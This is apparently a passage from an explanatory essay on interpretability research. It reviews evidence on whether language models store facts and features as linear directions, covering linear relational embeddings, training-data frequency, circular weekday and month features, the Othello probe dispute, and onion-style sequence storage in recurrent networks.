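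The facts were random, so they had none of the regularities that make king − queen equal man − woman. A linear map can read facts without such regularities if the network can adjust the subject's vector. Word2vec similarly adjusts vectors to raise the dot product between a word and its neighbours, such as "Paris" and "France", but it has no later layer that could select the answer to a particular question.

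Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for this structure in five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. They trained a map from the subject's hidden state to the unembedding of the answer's first token, and tested it on other subjects. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct answer ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. The values below are from the best layer, averaged over the five models.

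| Type of subject | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| People | 0.69 |
| Companies | 0.58 |
| Buildings | 0.56 |
| Programming languages | 0.55 |
| Films | 0.44 |

For people, the value at the input layer was 0.44, so the token embeddings already contained part of the signal, perhaps because a name hints at a person's language and origin. The rest appeared as the model processed the text, and the best layer was usually between half and four fifths of the way through the model. To check that the result didn't depend on their own collection of facts, Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on facts from Wikipedia in three of the models. The top answer was right 53% to 55% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer would be right 14% to 18% of the time.

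This is good evidence that many facts are linearly readable from hidden states, but weaker evidence that the model reads them that way. A trained map can use any information in s, whereas an LRE comes from the derivatives of the model's own computation, so it also tests how the later layers use s. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism by intervening in the small network, but they did not do this in the pretrained models.

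### How often the pair appears in the training text

A linear map works best for relations between well-known things. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the amount of training text explains this. For 25 factual relations, the researchers counted how often the subject and object appeared together in the training text of OLMo 1B, OLMo 7B and GPT-J, then compared each relation's average count with its share of successful LRE edits.

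The correlation was 0.82 for how often the subject and object appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J, and 4,000 times in OLMo 1B. Some relations passed 90% with fewer appearances, so these thresholds seem to be sufficient but not necessary.

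Merullo and colleagues also measured eight stages of OLMo's training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Relations whose pairs had already passed the threshold had good LREs even at the earliest stage. These results are stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, because they make it less likely that linear maps simply appear late in training. But models also recall the more common facts best, and the study didn't test the effect of changing the training text.

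In OLMo 3, Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker connection. Over 28 relations, the rank correlation between faithfulness and how often subject and object shared a document was 0.46. The correlation with the frequency of the object alone was higher, at 0.57. The two studies' results don't contradict each other, because one measured successful edits and the other faithfulness, but they suggest frequency explains only part of the variation.

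Frequency also affects word vectors. Merullo and colleagues cite Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, who linked the success of word analogies to how often the words appear in the text. But word2vec kept most of its analogies when Chiang and colleagues removed the sentences containing both words of a pair. A company's CEO is harder to infer from the remaining sentences than a word's gender, so it makes sense that factual relations would depend more on direct co-occurrence.

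### Why some relations fail

A low score can have several causes, only some of which are evidence against linear representations. Analogy accuracy in word vectors had already varied across relations, which suggested that no single explanation would cover them all.

Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the model uses a nonlinear computation for the relations that fail. The worst cases have the names of people or companies as answers, and they suggest that such large sets of answers may be too much to encode linearly at one layer. A lookup table in the MLP would cause this failure. Suppose one neuron becomes active only for questions about Apple's CEO and adds the right name. If Apple is not among the eight example companies, that neuron is inactive for all of them and its derivatives are close to zero. The average Jacobian then contains almost no information about Apple's CEO, even if the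 transformer reliably gives the right name.

The number of distinct answers cannot by itself explain why a linear map works for some relations and not others, although it fits the results for CEOs and parents. The map matches the model 88% of the time for countries' capitals, which have 24 distinct answers, but only 15% of the time for Pokémon evolutions, which have 44. For past tenses, which have 76, it matches 95% of the time. Familiar pairs and answers that resemble the subject seem to make a linear map possible even when every subject has its own answer.

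For some relations, how well the LRE works depends heavily on the layer. When GPT-J completes a sentence about which sport someone plays, the LRE works from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then fails abruptly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the later layers discard facts about the subject to make room for predicting the next word. If the prompt puts the sport directly after the name, so that the next word is the answer, faithfulness keeps rising. But the LRE for CEOs did badly at every layer they tried. The wrong layer can therefore explain a mediocre score for some relations, but probably not for CEOs, unless the relevant information is spread over several layers.

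A shortage of examples is also unlikely to explain the LRE failures, since scores for most relations stopped improving after about five examples. It is a more serious problem for maps that researchers train directly. A full matrix for GPT-J has about 17 million entries, while 90 companies and their CEOs provide only about 370,000 numbers to fit. A trained map could fit all 90 pairs perfectly and still fail on a new company, even if CEOs were linearly readable. The good average for companies in the study by Ravfogel and colleagues doesn't show whether CEOs are linearly readable either, because it combines several relations.

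A shortage of training text, by contrast, affects what the model learns. When Rohweder and colleagues extended their test of capitals to less prominent countries, the LRE was right for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset but only 5 of the 13 new ones. OLMo 3 itself gave the correct capital for all 22. When the LRE was wrong, it often produced the country's own name or a famous city associated with it, such as Paris for Morocco. So the same relation can be roughly linear for well-known subjects and not for others.

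Rohweder and colleagues propose that an LRE works if the answer is among the first things the model associates with the subject. They tested this with a method that was not given the relation. For each subject X, they used the prompt "X is known for" and subtracted the hidden state of another subject of the same type from that of X, to cancel most of what the two have in common. They multiplied the difference by the other subject's Jacobian and averaged the results over several such subjects. Then they checked how highly the average ranked the model's answer for each relation. This ranking predicted which relations have faithful LREs, with a rank correlation of 0.74 in OLMo 3 and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models.

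The ordinary logit lens predicted faithfulness better than this method did in GPT-J, Qwen3 8B and, by a tiny margin, Mistral 7B, so the Jacobians may not be essential. The method also underestimated the LREs' scores on relations with very few possible answers, such as the gender of a name. People aren't known for the gender of their name, but a linear map can still do well when there are only two possible answers. The method overestimated the LREs' scores for fathers, mothers and CEOs.

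Some failures come from the dataset. The hidden state at the end of an actor's name may represent someone else with the same surname. For the actor Barry Sobel, the method ranked words such as "Jewish" and "Israel" highly, which Rohweder and colleagues attribute to Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi. For a star called "rho01 Cnc", it gave "machining", because CNC also refers to computerised machine tools. In such cases the relation covers several kinds of subject, so a poor fit is not evidence that the relation for any one kind is nonlinear.

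Scoring only the first token of an answer can make a relation look more linear than it is. When OLMo 3 was asked where people had studied, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could match it in those cases without identifying any university. Merullo and colleagues excluded the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of the answers were Antarctica. The LRE for presidents' years of birth and election at first appeared perfect in OLMo 3 because both the map and the model were predicting the space before the number. The corrected scores were 74% and 79%.

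The same problem makes the failures for parents more convincing. More than half of the distinct fathers and mothers in the dataset share their first token with another, usually because they have the same first name. The map only had to find the first name, yet in OLMo 3 it matched the model in just 7% of cases. These relations have both rare pairs and hundreds of different answers, so the results don't show which causes the failures. Separating the two would require a relation that has hundreds of answers and whose pairs all appear thousands of times in the training text.

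## Features that are not single directions

When a linear map fails for a relation such as a company's CEO, it is hard to tell what the model does instead. For a few other features, researchers have worked out the arrangement in detail, and it is not a single direction. Such a feature could contradict any of three claims:

- Every feature lies on one line, so its value is an amount along a single direction.
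- Every feature lies in a small linear subspace, such as a plane, where it may have a shape of its own, such as a circle.
- A linear map can read every feature from the hidden state.

### Days and months in circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, disputed only the first claim. A feature with two coordinates may be two independent features, such as latitude and longitude, or a set of alternatives that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it in either way. A circle is irreducible. If one coordinate of a point on a circle of radius one is 0.6, the other must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the two are not independent.

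Engels and colleagues searched for features that are not single directions using sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned list. They grouped vectors that point in similar directions and examined the shape each group produced. In layer 7 of GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the right order. Among 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. They found few other examples they could interpret, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

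Analogy arithmetic fails on a circle. If the months are equally spaced around a circle of radius one, with January at (1, 0), the offset from January to February is about (−0.13, 0.5), and the offset from July to August is the exact opposite, (0.13, −0.5). Adding the first offset to July therefore gives (−1.13, 0.5), which is closest to June instead of August.

A linear probe can still identify a single month when the twelve months are evenly spaced around a unit circle. The dot product with January's vector is 1 for January, 0.87 for December and February, and lower for the rest, so a cut-off of 0.9 picks out January. "One month later" is a rotation by 30 degrees. A linear relational embedding could represent this relation as a matrix, but a constant offset cannot represent it.

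Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as which day is two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 correctly answered 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would, so a model can have the circles and still be unable to do this task.

They then fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the hidden states to positions on a circle. In each test, they moved the hidden state to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers of Llama and Mistral, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole hidden state with the other day's. The position in the plane is therefore enough for the later layers to identify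 the day. The experiment doesn't show that the model calculates by rotating, because the same edit would work if the later layers treated the seven positions as seven separate labels.

### A continuous ring or seven points

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between two days on the weekday circle mean anything. They moved Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The change was smoother at layer 28, close to the output, where an earlier study had intervened.

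Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the hidden state towards Sunday, and "very late" towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In sentences about when a train leaves, moving the hidden state halfway to the next day changed the predicted departure time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along a separate early-to-late direction changed the prediction by one to two hours.

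When a prompt was evenly divided between two days, the hidden state usually stayed in line with one of them rather than falling between them, but moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre. Each weekday therefore looks much like an ordinary direction, with a length that depends on how certain the day is, except that all seven lie in one plane. This weakens the case that weekdays require a new kind of feature, but doesn't explain their circular order.

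The evidence for seven separate states is not conclusive. Part of the stepwise pattern comes from the scores of the weekday tokens. Gupta and colleagues also say that low sensitivity to changes may not reliably identify the states a model normally uses. Weekdays are a discrete concept, so continuous ones such as colour or temperature might behave differently.

### The same circles in word embeddings

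The circular order also appears outside transformers. The months form a circle in the word embeddings that Karkada and colleagues made from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia by factorising a table close to the PMI table.

The proposed explanation is a symmetry in the text. How often two months appear together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. As a smaller example, suppose each season word has a PMI of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite season.

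| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| summer | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| autumn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| spring − winter | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| autumn − summer | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have exactly these dot products, and they lie on a circle. A single coordinate per word could not reproduce the table.

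The last two rows are opposites, so this text violates the equal-ratio condition for "the next season". The pattern is still regular, since each row is the previous one shifted by one place, but it produces a rotation instead of a constant offset.

For twelve months, the same symmetry gives each month the coordinates

a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, and so on,

where θ is the month's angle in the year. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between two months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. In that case, aₙ is proportional to 1/√(1 + (πσn)²), where a larger σ means a slower decline. The first two coordinates are therefore the largest, and they trace the circle. The next two go round twice a year and bend it into a saddle, a shape that earlier work had also reported.

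Historical years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. The word embeddings followed this curve, with kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses unusually often. A linear probe can still read the year from the curve, because a weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line. The theory's bound on the probe's mean squared error falls roughly as 1/r for years and 1/√r for places on a map, where r is the number of components.

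In the transformer Gemma 2 2B, the hidden states for months and for the years from 1700 to 2020 closely resembled the predicted curves. One difference was that years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had unusually similar hidden states, because Gemma splits numbers into digits. The proofs cover only word embeddings, so they explain why text would favour a circle but not why a transformer's layers preserve it.

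Karkada and colleagues also combined the seasons with the attribute model of word co-occurrence. In the combined model, attributes such as gender keep their constant offsets and the seasons form a circle in a subspace at right angles to those offsets, so one embedding can contain both kinds of structure.

The circles in transformers refute the claim that every feature lies on one line. Because word vectors have the same circles, they are evidence only against a narrower version of the inference from word vectors to transformers, in which the king and queen example is the model for every concept. Karkada and colleagues published their result in 2026, but researchers could have looked for the circle much earlier, since Wikipedia text and methods for factorising PMI tables were available by 2014.

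### The Othello dispute

A transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello seemed for a time to have a feature that linear probes could not read. In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the eight-layer model on lists of moves from 20 million random games, without showing it the board. Its top prediction for the next move was legal 99.99% of the time.

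Li and colleagues then tried to read the contents of each square from the hidden states. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, while a small neural network was wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. They concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's discs. The table shows the accuracy of each method in its best layer, on the same model.

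| Method | Labels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common state | Black, white, empty | 61.8 |
| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| Small neural network | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert the labels "mine" and "yours" into "black" and "white", and back. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black if m·t is +1 and white if it is −1. If the hidden state has one direction for m and another for t, a linear probe can read either m or t, but no cut-off on a weighted sum of the two gives the right colour in all four cases. A small neural network can compute the product.

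The relative labels also suit the task, because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players when the discs are labeled "mine" and "yours". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, another 2023 study, reports that a linear probe succeeds with these labels even in a one-layer version of the model.

Nanda and colleagues also used the new directions to steer the model. In 1,000 test positions, they changed the owner of one disc by adding a vector to the hidden state at each layer. They counted legal moves that the model missed and illegal moves that it predicted as errors. The average was 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient-based edits by Li and colleagues and 2.72 with no edit.

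The Othello result therefore supports the expectation of linear structure. Nanda and colleagues trace that expectation to Mikolov's work on word vectors, and they present their result as evidence that the expectation has predictive power. Because of it, they looked for a linear representation after a published experiment had failed to find one.

Changing the labels after a failed probe is also risky, because a researcher with enough freedom to redefine a feature could make almost any representation look linear. Here the change was small, and the steering results supported it. Some attention heads also attended only to one player's moves, as we would expect if the model tracks "mine" and "yours". Even so, a failed linear probe is evidence only about the feature as the researcher labelled it.

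### Storing a sequence by magnitude

A clearer counterexample comes from recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The network has to hold the entire sequence in one hidden state before it starts repeating it. Networks with 48 to 1,024 dimensions repeated at least 95% of the sequences perfectly.

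The smallest networks encoded each token's position by magnitude. A token has the same direction wherever it occurs, and the network adds later tokens at smaller scales. Similarly, the sequence 3, 1, 4 can be stored as 3.14, where each digit's place determines how much it contributes. To recover the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest component, receives that token as its next input and removes its component, which leaves the next token's component as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation.

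They tested the onion representation by editing the hidden state to change tokens in the stored sequence. One editing method assumed a separate linear subspace for each position, another assumed one for each pair of neighbouring tokens, and the third assumed the onion representation. The table shows the percentage of edits that made the network produce the intended sequence.

| Dimensions | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Onion |
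|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The onion edits also work in large networks that have linear subspaces, so their success doesn't prove that a network uses an onion representation. The evidence that the small networks use one is that edits based on subspaces failed in them. In networks with 64 dimensions, linear probes and small neural networks also failed to read the sequence in one step, but probes that removed one token at a time succeeded.

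The failure of linear probing contradicts the claim that a linear map can decode every feature. But the onion representation is still linear in two other senses. Csordás and colleagues replace one token with another at a given position by adding the same vector whatever the rest of the sequence is, so the offsets are parallel and steering works.

The result is evidence against generalizing from linear structure in word vectors to the hidden states of every neural network, but it is much weaker evidence about transformers. A GRU must store the whole sequence in one vector, whereas a transformer can use attention to access the hidden states of earlier tokens. The GRUs also used linear subspaces when their hidden states were large enough.

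Csordás and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that onion representations could also appear in transformers, because a large language model has to represent an enormous number of features in a relatively small residual stream.
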